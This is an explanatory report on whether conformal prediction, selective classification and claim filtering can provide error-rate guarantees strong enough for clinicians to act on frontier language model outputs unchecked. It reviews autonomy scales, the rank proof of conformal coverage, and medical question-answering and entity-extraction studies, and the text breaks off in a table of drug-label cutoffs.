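# Can distribution-free guarantees make frontier AI outputs safe to defer to in clinics?

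## What deferring to a model in a clinic would require

Conformal prediction, selective classification and learned abstention are methods for limiting how often someone acts on a wrong answer from a machine-learning model. Conformal prediction returns a list of candidate answers, long enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Selective classification lets a model answer only the cases it is likely to get right, and learned abstention trains the model to decline the others. With suitable calibration, each can provide a distribution-free guarantee, which is a limit on the error rate that holds for any distribution of the data, provided that new cases resemble past ones in a precise sense. Such guarantees are attractive in medicine because if a hospital could know in advance that no more than 1 in 100 of a model's outputs would be wrong, its clinicians might reasonably stop checking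 every one.

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to Healthcare News' *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*. Increasingly, that AI is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. Most frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text which fragment tends to come next, then write one fragment at a time. Given a patient's notes and test results, such a model can produce a ranked list of diagnoses, a draft radiology report or a drug order with dose and duration. These outputs go wrong in different ways, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong, while a report may contain one false statement among thirty, and an order can name the right drug at a dangerous dose.

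### From advice to action

How much an error matters depends on what happens to the output next. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) proposes a five-level scale for this.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the treatment guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends an antibiotic; the clinician writes the order |
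| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order; nothing reaches the pharmacy until a clinician approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the order itself, within fixed limits on patients and drugs |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Follows the patient over time and changes the treatment as results come in |

A level applies to one task and one action in one workflow, so the same model can be at A1 for diagnosis and at A3 for repeat prescriptions. The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the system starts preparing actions that a computer can execute, and a clinician must give explicit, informed authorization for each case before release. At A3, the clinician no longer has to authorize each case, and Utah's prescribing pilots are now testing this step. Liu and Liu would require anyone moving from A2 to A3 to write a safety case that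 ties the system's authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the risks that remain. They treat greater autonomy as optional and consider A1 or A2 a good place to stop.

Much current design still relies on a clinician to supervise the model. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) describes an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk, protocol-driven work for a clinician to review, with deliberate friction at the risky steps. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale from informational tools (L0) to supervised agents (L3) and matches existing benchmarks to the actions each level permits. Even the top level assumes a supervisor, so a good score at that level is weak evidence for removing one.

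The formal level can also overstate how much oversight there is in practice. A clinician who approves two hundred prepared orders a day without reading them works at A2 on paper but has in effect moved to A3, because A2 requires informed approval.

### Better than physicians, and still wrong

On written cases, models now beat physicians at diagnosis by a wide margin. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) reports that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in about 16% of 302. The model and the physicians did not face the same set of cases, so the size of the gap is approximate, and stronger models have since replaced o3. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists further comparisons that favour AI, including one in which AMIE, Google's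 system for diagnostic conversation, outperformed physicians in simulated examinations. There is much less evidence from ordinary wards. In *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) found that most work on AI agents in medicine still consists of technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. Averages can also hide weaknesses, so researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, built PrIME-LLM, a benchmark that scores five domains of clinical reasoning separately and, as Medical Economics reported, penalizes uneven performance.

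If the 60% figure is exactly right, the model is far better than the physicians, but its first answer is still wrong in two out of five hard cases. A clinician would have good reason to consult it but would still need to check its first answer before acting on it.

### Accuracy, calibrated confidence and a guaranteed error rate

People who say a model is "reliable" may mean any of three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

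Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right. A clinician who knows that a model is right 95% of the time cannot tell from that alone whether its answer for a particular patient is among the 5% that are wrong.

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p. Calibration does not require skill. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for separating safe cases from unsafe ones. A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right in 95% of cases but claims 99.9% confidence in all of them.

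A guaranteed error rate limits how often a model's answers will be wrong in future use. The user picks the highest error rate they will accept, alpha, and the method sets a rule for when to answer so that P(wrong | answered) stays at or below alpha. (Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee for lists of answers.) The guarantee can hold even for a mediocre model with poorly calibrated confidence, but such a model will be less useful because it will have to decline most cases to stay within the limit.

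The last two properties are closely related. If a model's confidence were perfectly calibrated on a clinic's own patients, acting only on answers with at least 95% confidence would be enough to keep the expected error rate at or below 5%. But a hospital can only estimate calibration from a limited number of past cases, and the estimate may make the model look more reliable than it is. A proper guarantee requires a threshold that accounts for this sampling uncertainty.

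A model's stated confidence has the same problem. When a language model writes "I am 95% confident", it generates the number by the same process as the diagnosis, without comparing it with what happened to patients. The model's internal probabilities are not much better as they stand, because they measure how likely a particular wording is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can therefore split the probability that belongs to one disease. Fluency is no guide either. The AMA defines hallucinations as "seemingly convincing but incorrect conclusions or recommendations from AI", and a model can easily state high confidence in a convincing error.

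If a hospital reviews 500 past cases in which a model reported at least 95% confidence and finds 60 wrong answers, the model was right in only 88% of those cases. Its reported confidence may still be useful, because answers with higher confidence may be right more often, and a method can use that ordering. But the guarantee has to come from counting errors in past cases with known right answers. Statisticians call such cases a calibration set when they are used this way to set a threshold.

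### Two words that point in two directions

In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training a system to pass some cases to a human, whereas in the debate over clinical practice, the person defers to the machine. From here on, deferring to a model means acting on its output without checking it case by case. A hand-over means the system passes a case to a clinician, and abstention means it declines to answer, regardless of who takes the case next.

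"Coverage" has two meanings in papers about uncertainty, and both are percentages. In conformal prediction, it is the probability that the prediction set, the list of candidate answers, contains the right one. In selective classification, it is the share of cases the system answers. So "90% coverage" can mean that the list misses the right answer one time in ten, or that the system declines to answer for one patient in ten and may be wrong about any number of the rest. From here on, this report uses "coverage" only in the conformal sense and calls the share of cases answered the "answer rate".

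### Who thinks clinicians should defer

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA opinion piece published in August 2026 by the oncologist and health-policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and colleagues, makes the boldest case for deferring. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and as physicians who rely on them lose skill. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, adding a human makes the result worse. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quotes their forecast that such systems will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Some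 of the authors have a stake in the question. They include Vinod Khosla and, as EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* points out, Neal Khosla, the chief executive of a health-technology company.

The counterintuitive claim about human review is arithmetically sound. In an invented example, a model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors but also overturns 3% of its correct answers. The reviewer corrects 20 errors and introduces about 28, raising the total from 50 to roughly 58. If the reviewer instead sees only the 100 most doubtful cases, and the model got 30 of these wrong, the same rates correct 12 errors and introduce about 2, lowering the total to about 40. The argument leaves out this kind of selective review, which may work better than checking everything or nothing if the system can flag its doubtful answers.

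*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI act alone on patients who meet defined delegation criteria and support the clinician on the rest. It applies the idea to a tool used in histopathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. The scheme depends on the criteria being right, and a statistical guarantee could help with that.

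The professional bodies lean firmly against deferring to AI. The AMA's August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), sets out five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgment and stewardship of technology. It allows tasks to move to technology and calls for physicians to help decide "where human oversight remains essential", which suggests that it may not be essential everywhere. It gives no error rate at which checking could stop. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, was blunter, telling Owens that physicians have to be in the loop as things stand. In October the association added a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the October framework makes evidence and sustained performance a condition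 for any clinical function and raises the question of who is accountable for what the agent does. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making", a position that Emanuel and colleagues quote and reject.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard raise a different objection in Annals of Internal Medicine, one that better models would not remove. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at diagnosis from written cases and health records, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they argue that treatment is different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone has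 to be accountable for the deviation. That person must still reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out.

Accountability alone can't require physicians to check every output, because they already answer for treatment based on automated blood counts that they do not repeat by hand. A more direct problem for statistical guarantees is that an error rate can only be measured against an agreed right answer. For a diagnosis, there often is one eventually. There may not be one for whether a frail 88-year-old should start a blood thinner, and in that case a guarantee can't be calibrated, however many past cases are available.

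In its summary of the JAMA piece, the clinical reference service epocrates notes that payment systems still have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human.

### What a guarantee would have to specify

"95% reliable" alone tells a clinic very little, partly because it leaves out which errors are counted. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues for AI teammates over AI doctors, credits the chest X-ray system ChestLink with 99.9% sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that a system flags, so that figure limits missed disease but not false alarms. For a drug order, the clinic might care about harmful doses and hardly at all about a choice between two equivalent tablets. A guarantee that counts each as one error limits their combined rate, which isn't the rate the clinic wants to limit.

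A clinic also needs to know how the error rate varies between groups of patients. An error rate of 5% across 10,000 people could mean 3% among 9,000 of them and 23% among the other 1,000. This would satisfy a 5% marginal guarantee, which holds only on average, but a clinic that mainly treats the 1,000 would be relying on a figure that doesn't apply to most of its patients.

The calibration cases came from particular hospitals in particular months, with one version of the model and one way of writing notes. If any of these changes, the threshold may no longer deliver the rate it was set for, even though the number on the screen will look the same.

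Someone also has to handle the cases the system does not answer. A system can keep its error rate to 1% by answering only the 30 easiest cases in 1,000, but this leaves the clinic with the other 970, including all the hard ones, and saves very little time.

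## How conformal prediction builds a set of answers with guaranteed coverage

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version of conformal prediction in 1998. It required refitting the model for each new case, which is infeasible for a large language model. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues described split conformal prediction, which takes less computation because it leaves the model unchanged and needs only its outputs on a calibration set not used in training. This is now the most widely used version.

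### From 500 past cases to a threshold

Suppose an emergency department wants a list of possible diagnoses for each breathless patient, with the right one on the list 90% of the time. The error level, alpha, is then 0.10. The department has records of 500 past patients whose final diagnoses it knows, and a model that divides probability among a fixed set of diagnoses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a procedure that has three steps in this case.

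1. Score the past cases. A nonconformity score says how badly a candidate answer fits what the model produced. The simplest is one minus the model's probability for that answer: s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), where x is the patient's record and y the diagnosis. The department computes it for the right diagnosis of each past patient. If the model gave that diagnosis 83%, the score is 0.17. If the model gave it only 2%, the score is 0.98.
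2. Set the threshold. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Here 501 × 0.90 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. Suppose it is 0.88.
3. Build the list for a new patient. Keep every diagnosis that scores 0.88 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

The list has three entries for a patient with pneumonia at 52%, pulmonary embolism at 27%, heart failure at 14% and the rest much lower, but only one for a patient with heart failure at 93%.

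The extra 1 in n + 1 stands for the new patient, who joins the same ranking. Ninety percent of 500 is 450, so the correction only moves the threshold from position 450 to 451. It matters more when the target is strict. If the formula gives a position beyond the last score, the threshold becomes infinite and the list has to include every candidate diagnosis. At an error level of 1%, this happens with fewer than 99 calibration cases. At 0.1%, it happens with fewer than 999, so a department that will tolerate only one miss in a thousand needs about a thousand confirmed diagnoses before the method can rule anything out.

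### Why the right answer makes the list

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the 501 cases (500 old and one new) are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution. Roughly, someone given the records shuffled and without dates could do no better than chance at picking out the new one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that exchangeable cases must all follow the same distribution but need not be independent. Drawing 501 records at random from a hospital's archive makes them exchangeable, even though each draw slightly changes what is left for the next. If the hospital calibrates the threshold on spring patients and uses it in a winter flu season, the cases are not exchangeable.

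The proof is a short argument about ranks, which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives in informal form. Apply the same scoring rule to all 501 cases, using the right diagnosis each time. Nobody knows the right diagnosis for the new patient yet, but there is one, and it has a score. Because the cases are exchangeable, so are their scores. If no two scores are equal, the new patient's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) puts the same idea in terms of a bag: tip all the cases into it, and the new one is equally likely to be any of them. So

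P(rank of the new score ≤ 451) = 451/501 ≈ 0.9002.

The right diagnosis is on the list exactly when the new score falls within the threshold, which is the 451st smallest of the old scores. This is the same as the new score ranking in the first 451. If the new score is below the threshold, at most 450 old scores are lower, so its rank is 451 or better. If it is above, at least 451 are lower, so its rank is 452 or worse. Ties can only raise the probability that the right diagnosis is on the list. Without ties, coverage also can't exceed 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1), here about 90.2%, so it doesn't far exceed its target.

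The guarantee is distribution-free because the argument doesn't depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the model. But it holds only if the scoring rule is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration answers. If the department tries twenty prompts on its 500 cases, keeps the best one and calibrates on the same cases, their scores will be lower than a new patient's, and the threshold will be too tight.

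### One calibration set is one draw

The 90% is an average over two sources of chance, which new patient arrives and which 500 past patients were in the calibration set. A hospital calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, so its coverage over all future patients is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%.

Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) derives how this number varies. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the share of all patients who would score below a given calibration case is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A hospital's coverage is the 451st smallest of its 500 such shares, so it follows Beta(451, 50), a member of a standard family of distributions for proportions. The mean is 451/501, as the proof requires. Coverage falls between about 87% and 92.5% in 95% of calibrations, and below 90% in nearly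 half. If twenty hospitals each calibrated on 500 of their own patients, nine or ten would probably fall short of the stated 90%, most by a point or two.

With 100 calibration cases, the range of coverage widens to about 84% to 95%, and with 1,000 it narrows to about 88% to 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 enough for most purposes. A hospital that wants more assurance about its own threshold can also choose a stricter one, which makes the lists longer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to set it so that coverage falls below the target for no more than a chosen share of calibration sets. With 500 cases, using the 462nd score instead of the 451st brings that share under 5% and raises average coverage to about 92%. This guarantee is more useful for a clinic that plans to act on the output, though it requires cases to be independent, not merely exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction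 via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) examines how the distribution of coverage shifts when cases depend on one another or the population changes.

Audits also add noise because they check a limited number of cases. Paulo Marques derived the distribution of coverage over a finite batch of new cases in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023). In the emergency department, it would be normal for the answer set to contain the correct answer for anywhere from about 83 to 96 of the next 100 patients, so a count of 85 is weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

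### Where the scores come from

The guarantee holds for any score, but the length of the lists depends heavily on which score the hospital uses. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, each list would be a random sample of the possible diagnoses, just large enough to reach the coverage target. With ten possible diagnoses and a 90% target, each patient's list would contain about nine.

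When a model shows its probabilities, the natural first choice of score for an answer is one minus its probability. For a multiple-choice question, a program can read off how likely the model is to write each option letter next. Some closed models expose part of this information to outside programs, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical question answering, used it to compute scores for GPT models. Scoring by one minus the probability gives the shortest lists on average, but the lists tend to miss the correct answer too often on hard groups of cases and too rarely on easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets, a common alternative, are meant to spread the misses more evenly. They score an answer by adding up the probabilities from the top of the model's ranking down to that answer, so heart failure would score 0.52 + 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.93 for the first patient above.

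Other models return only text. For these, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, proposed asking the same question about 30 times and using the share of samples that give each answer. They calculated that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 samples, but a conformal score only has to put answers in a sensible order, which takes far fewer. Because answers often tie when samples are few, they also used how scattered the samples were and how close each answer was in meaning to the most common one. They tested this on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, treating it as if it were closed. On trivia questions at 75% coverage, their method's lists averaged 1.43 answers, against 1.55 for the best competing method, which did use the model's probabilities.

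When answers are sampled rather than drawn from a fixed menu, the right answer may never appear. Su and colleagues give a calibration case an infinite score when that happens. Suppose it happens in 60 of 500 cases. Only 440 scores are finite, so the 451st-smallest score, which sets the threshold, is infinite, and the list has to include every sampled answer. Even then, the list will contain the right answer only about 88% of the time. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) keep such cases because dropping them would change the population that the threshold describes. The share of these cases in the calibration set is then the lowest error level the method can reach, about 12% in this example.

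Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this floor in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, using six sets of questions, two of them medical exams rewritten without the answer options. They drew 20 samples per question from open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually fell short of the target when they set the error level below the floor, and met the target or came very close when they set it above. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The floor can be very high. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) reports average coverage of just 65% across 30 combinations of model and question set.

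Someone also has to decide when a sampled answer counts as right. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used a program to rate how similar two sentences are, and accepted an answer that scored at least 0.7 against the reference. Two drug orders that differ only in the dose can be nearly identical as sentences, so such a rule could count a tenfold overdose as correct, and the guarantee would still be mathematically valid.

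Better scores shorten the lists. Wang and colleagues combined answer frequency with a measure of how much the question changes the model's predictions at each internal layer. On MedMCQA, a large set of English-language medical exam questions, their score gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B lists averaging 1.63 options at a 70% coverage target, compared with 1.84 for a score based only on how spread out the model's answers were. But their score requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a closed frontier model doesn't have.

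### Valid coverage from weak models

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, shows that a valid guarantee can be of little use when the model is weak. The November 2026 study tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, an Arabic-centred model built on Llama 2. It used 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from the MedAraBench benchmark, nearly all with four or five options.

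Mariya divided the questions at random 100 times, using a quarter to correct the model's confidence, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. The correction, called temperature scaling, divides the model's log-scores by a single fitted number, which makes extreme confidence less extreme. Two models, two languages, raw or corrected probabilities and three targets (80%, 90% and 95%) make 24 settings. In all 24, average coverage came within 0.006 of the target, or 0.6 percentage points. These are the results for corrected probabilities at the 90% target:

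| Model and language | First answer right | Coverage | Average share of options listed | Lists with every option | Lists with one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 90.5% | 63% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 90.1% | 78% | 40% | 5% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 90.2% | 86% | 55% | 1% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 90.0% | 89% | 67% | 0.2% |

Jais in Arabic is the extreme case. It chose option C for 60% of the questions, although C was right for only 24%. Its lists still reached 90% coverage because they included 89% of the options on average. Random selection would need to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. Qwen's raw confidence was also unreliable. It was above 99% for 69% of the English questions, but the model answered only about two thirds of those correctly. Temperature scaling removed most of this overconfidence but barely changed the average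 length of the lists, because it doesn't give the model new knowledge.

Lowering the coverage target shortens the lists more. Qwen's English lists averaged 1.85 of the four options at 80% coverage, compared with 2.51 at 90% and 2.96 at 95%. Results varied more when the questions were randomly divided only once, which is closer to what a hospital would have. Qwen's English coverage ranged from 86.0% to 93.5% across these single divisions, and coverage also differed between medical specialties.

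Mariya does not attribute the gap between English and Arabic to language, because the two exams differ in subject and level. Mariya also warns against treating exam results as evidence of clinical safety. A frontier model should get many more of these questions right and return much shorter lists. But if a model's first answer is right 95% of the time and the user asks for 90% coverage, the basic method can only bring coverage down to the target by returning some empty lists. To avoid empty lists, the user has to set a stricter target, or always include the first answer and accept more coverage than the target requires.

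### Acting on a list

A clinician can sometimes act on the whole list. If the same antibiotic treats all three infections on it, it may hardly matter which one the patient has. For the breathless patient, the diagnosis matters because pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure call for different drugs, and giving all of them could do harm. Someone has to choose, and a clinic that deferred to the model would be handing it that choice. The theorem guarantees that the list contains the right answer at the stated rate, but it doesn't limit the list's length or pick one answer, so a list like this counts as advice on Liu and Liu's scale.

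The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all the lists, so it doesn't justify acting without checking whenever a list has a single entry. A list containing every option always includes the right answer, so all the misses occur among the shorter lists. For Jais in Arabic, two thirds of the lists contained every option, and about three in ten of the rest left out the right answer.

At the 90% target, Qwen produced enough one-option lists for Mariya to check them separately. In English, these lists were right 83.8% of the time with raw probabilities and 86.7% with corrected ones. In Arabic, the figures were 70.8% and 78.1%. A clinic that took "90% coverage" to mean it could act on one-option lists would have acted on a wrong answer about 29 times in 100 in Arabic with raw probabilities, the worst of these cases. Limiting errors among the cases a clinic chooses to act on requires a different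 guarantee.

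## Removing doubtful claims from free-text medical answers

A prediction set suits a question with a few distinct answers. A paragraph of advice has far too many possible wordings to score, and a list that reliably included an error-free one would be too long to read. Even a short list would be little help, because a clinician given eight versions of a discharge letter, with a promise that at least one was free of errors, would still have to check all eight.

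Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, returned a single text instead of a list and made it less specific until it was likely enough to be true. They use the example of asking where Abraham Lincoln was born. The right answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. If a model names the wrong Kentucky town, its answer is false, but "in Kentucky" would be true.

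Mohri and Hashimoto treat each statement y as representing E(y), the set of all statements that imply it. For example, "in Kentucky" represents every birthplace in the state. The full right answer belongs to E(y) exactly when y is true, so guaranteeing that the set contains the right answer also guarantees that the statement is true. The reader sees only the statement. The simplest way to make an answer with many claims less specific is to delete some of them, which is called claim filtering.

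### From labelled claims to a threshold

A clinic that wanted to filter a model's answers would go through five steps.

1. Split each answer into single claims, usually with another language model.
2. Score each claim. One common score asks the model the same question several times and counts how many of the other answers agree with the claim.
3. Label every claim in the calibration answers true or false, and find each answer's safe threshold. This is the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim when only the claims scoring above it are kept.
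4. Choose one of these safe thresholds by the same rule as for prediction sets. For a 90% guarantee with 500 calibration answers, it is the 451st smallest.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above that threshold, and merge the rest into readable text.

Suppose a calibration answer has a true claim scoring 0.95, a false one at 0.80, a true one at 0.70 and a false one at 0.40. The answer's safe threshold is 0.80, which removes both false claims but also the true one at 0.70. An answer with no false claims has a safe threshold of zero.

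If the answers are exchangeable, then by the same rank argument as before, a new answer's safe threshold is at or below the chosen one at least 90% of the time. When it is, every claim left in the answer is true. An empty answer has to count as correct, because otherwise an answer whose most confident claim is false would have no safe threshold.

The guarantee covers the whole answer, so it is much stricter than a limit on the share of false claims. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, all 20 are true only 82% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each claim to have about a 99.5% chance of being true.

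Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but not on medical questions. Filtering kept most of the claims and raised the share of outputs with no false claims from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions people had typed into a search engine, and from 75% to 95% for competition mathematics.

### What a 90% guarantee leaves of a medical answer

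Medical answers fared worse. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, how often people need a shingles vaccine. It replied that the vaccine is usually for adults of 50 and over, that it comes in two doses 2 to 6 months apart, and that people should have it once in their lifetime and consult a healthcare provider. Filtering at 90% removed nearly all of this answer, while filtering at 63% left almost all of it. Neither version is much use to a clinic that wants to stop checking, because the first has hardly any content and the second comes from a procedure that allows a false claim in more than a third of such answers.

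The filter removes so much because the scores are poor at separating true claims from false ones. With perfect scores, it would remove only false claims. But if more than a tenth of the calibration answers contain a false claim that scores above 0.95, the threshold has to exceed 0.95 for every answer, and the filter also removes every true claim that scores below the threshold.

Cherian and colleagues therefore learned a better score by combining four simple ones, including agreement between repeated answers and the model's own rating of each claim. They used 1,421 medical questions to find the weights that kept the most claims, then randomly split the remaining questions 100 times into 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. At the 90% level, the learned score still deleted 61% of claims on average, compared with 76% for agreement alone.

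They also let the guarantee vary by question. Their method uses features of the question and answer to predict the level at which at least 70% of the claims would survive. It then calibrates these levels with a conditional conformal algorithm, which can also provide guarantees for separate groups. The stated levels should then be well calibrated among similar questions. On the medical questions, they ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates.

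This tells a clinician which answers need more care, but the error rate now depends on how much of the text is to be kept. A clinic that required a level of 95% before acting on an answer unchecked could not have used any of these. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to variable levels for the same reason and keep the level fixed. They rank an answer's claims from most to least probable, multiply the probabilities down the ranking, and stop before the product falls below a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.80, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps three claims. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so they pool scores from several language models and calibrate the threshold on labelled answers. In their experiments, this met the chosen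 level and kept substantially more true claims than earlier methods.

Even a better rule needs scores that identify false claims. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, compared six scores on non-medical text from three small open models. Their measure equals 1 when a score ranks every false claim as more doubtful than every true one, and about the share of claims that are false when scoring is random. Random scoring got 0.19, 0.17 and 0.14 on the three models, while the best score got 0.36, 0.37 and 0.24. The newest model, Gemma 3 12B, seems to have made the smallest share of false claims, and the best score beat random scoring by the smallest margin on that model. If frontier models follow this pattern, there will be fewer errors to remove, but they will be harder to find. Three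 small models are weak evidence for that.

### Empty answers that count as correct

An empty answer counts as correct, so a filter can meet its target even when the answers it does return are less reliable than the target suggests. Suppose it returns nothing for 60 of 100 questions, and 10 of the other 40 answers contain a false claim. Ninety outputs contain no false claim, so the filter meets a 90% target, but a quarter of the answers a clinician could act on are wrong. In general, the error rate among non-empty answers can be as high as alpha, the error rate the target allows, divided by the share of answers that aren't empty, here 0.10/0.40.

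The first two measures in this table were already in use but can miss the problem, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed the last four in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Outputs with no false claim, including empty ones |
| Power | True claims that survive |
| Non-empty rate | Outputs that keep at least one claim |
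| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty outputs with no false claim |
| Sufficient correctness | Outputs with enough correct information to answer the question |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among outputs that had enough before filtering |

In the invented example, empirical factuality is 90%, the non-empty rate is 40% and non-vacuous empirical factuality is 75%.

The study, published in March 2026, examined retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents supplied with the question. It used biographies of 601 people, 1,050 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 search-engine questions, and again included no medical material. Each question came with a text sufficient to answer it, an optimistic assumption for a hospital. The scoring models were open and had up to 117 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, split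 and labelled the claims.

At high targets, few true claims survived under any score, and many outputs were empty. Larger scoring models didn't reliably help. With a 95% target, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did as well as the 32-billion one on all three sets of questions. On the biographies, a 184-million-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well as the language models or better. It needed about a thirtieth of the computation per call that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, would need. On the mathematics problems, the language models kept more true claims. Asking them for a number instead of a yes or no helped, as did averaging five attempts, but asking them to reason first made no consistent difference. A hospital could therefore run a small checker on its own computers, provided that it had a trusted text to check against.

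Chen and colleagues then broke the exchangeability assumption in two ways. They first calibrated on 50 human-labelled examples from GPT-4 and applied the resulting threshold to text from other models. Empirical factuality could fall below the target, and it dropped sharply on the mathematics problems. Some of the support-checking scores held up when Qwen3-4B wrote the text, but filtering with them removed many more true claims, and they did worse when Llama-3.2-3B wrote it. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration must use the same writing and scoring models as deployment.

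In the other test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible falsehoods that a language model accepted as something it might have written. Empirical factuality dropped sharply as the share rose, and on the mathematics problems it dropped rapidly even at 10%. When 25% of the claims in use were false replacements, planting 10% in the calibration answers left factuality far below the target. Planting 25% restored factuality but left many more outputs empty.

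This is a severe test, since a hospital is unlikely to see a quarter of a model's true claims replaced with convincing false ones. But if staff copy a wrong diagnosis from note to note, they could cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because a claim that repeats the diagnosis will look well supported.

### Extracting single facts from drug labels and X-ray reports

Filtering is more likely to work on a narrower task, in which the model extracts single items from a document, such as drug names, side effects or findings on a scan, instead of writing prose. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, applied this to 1,000 US drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. The filter accepts items with high enough confidence, and a person reviews the rest. An item's confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities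 the model gave to the item's fragments of text. The aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong items among those accepted, so a single error no longer makes the whole document count as wrong.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, extracted items from drug labels and X-ray reports. The limit was 5% for the labels and 10% for the reports, and each category had its own cutoff.

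| Category | Confidence needed | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Labels: adverse reactions | 0.479 | 0% |
| Labels: indications and usage | 0.701 | 0% |
| Labels: contraindications | above 0.999 | 41.5% |
| Labels: drug interactions | above 0.999 | 59.8% |
| Labels: pediatric use | no cutoff was enough | 100% |
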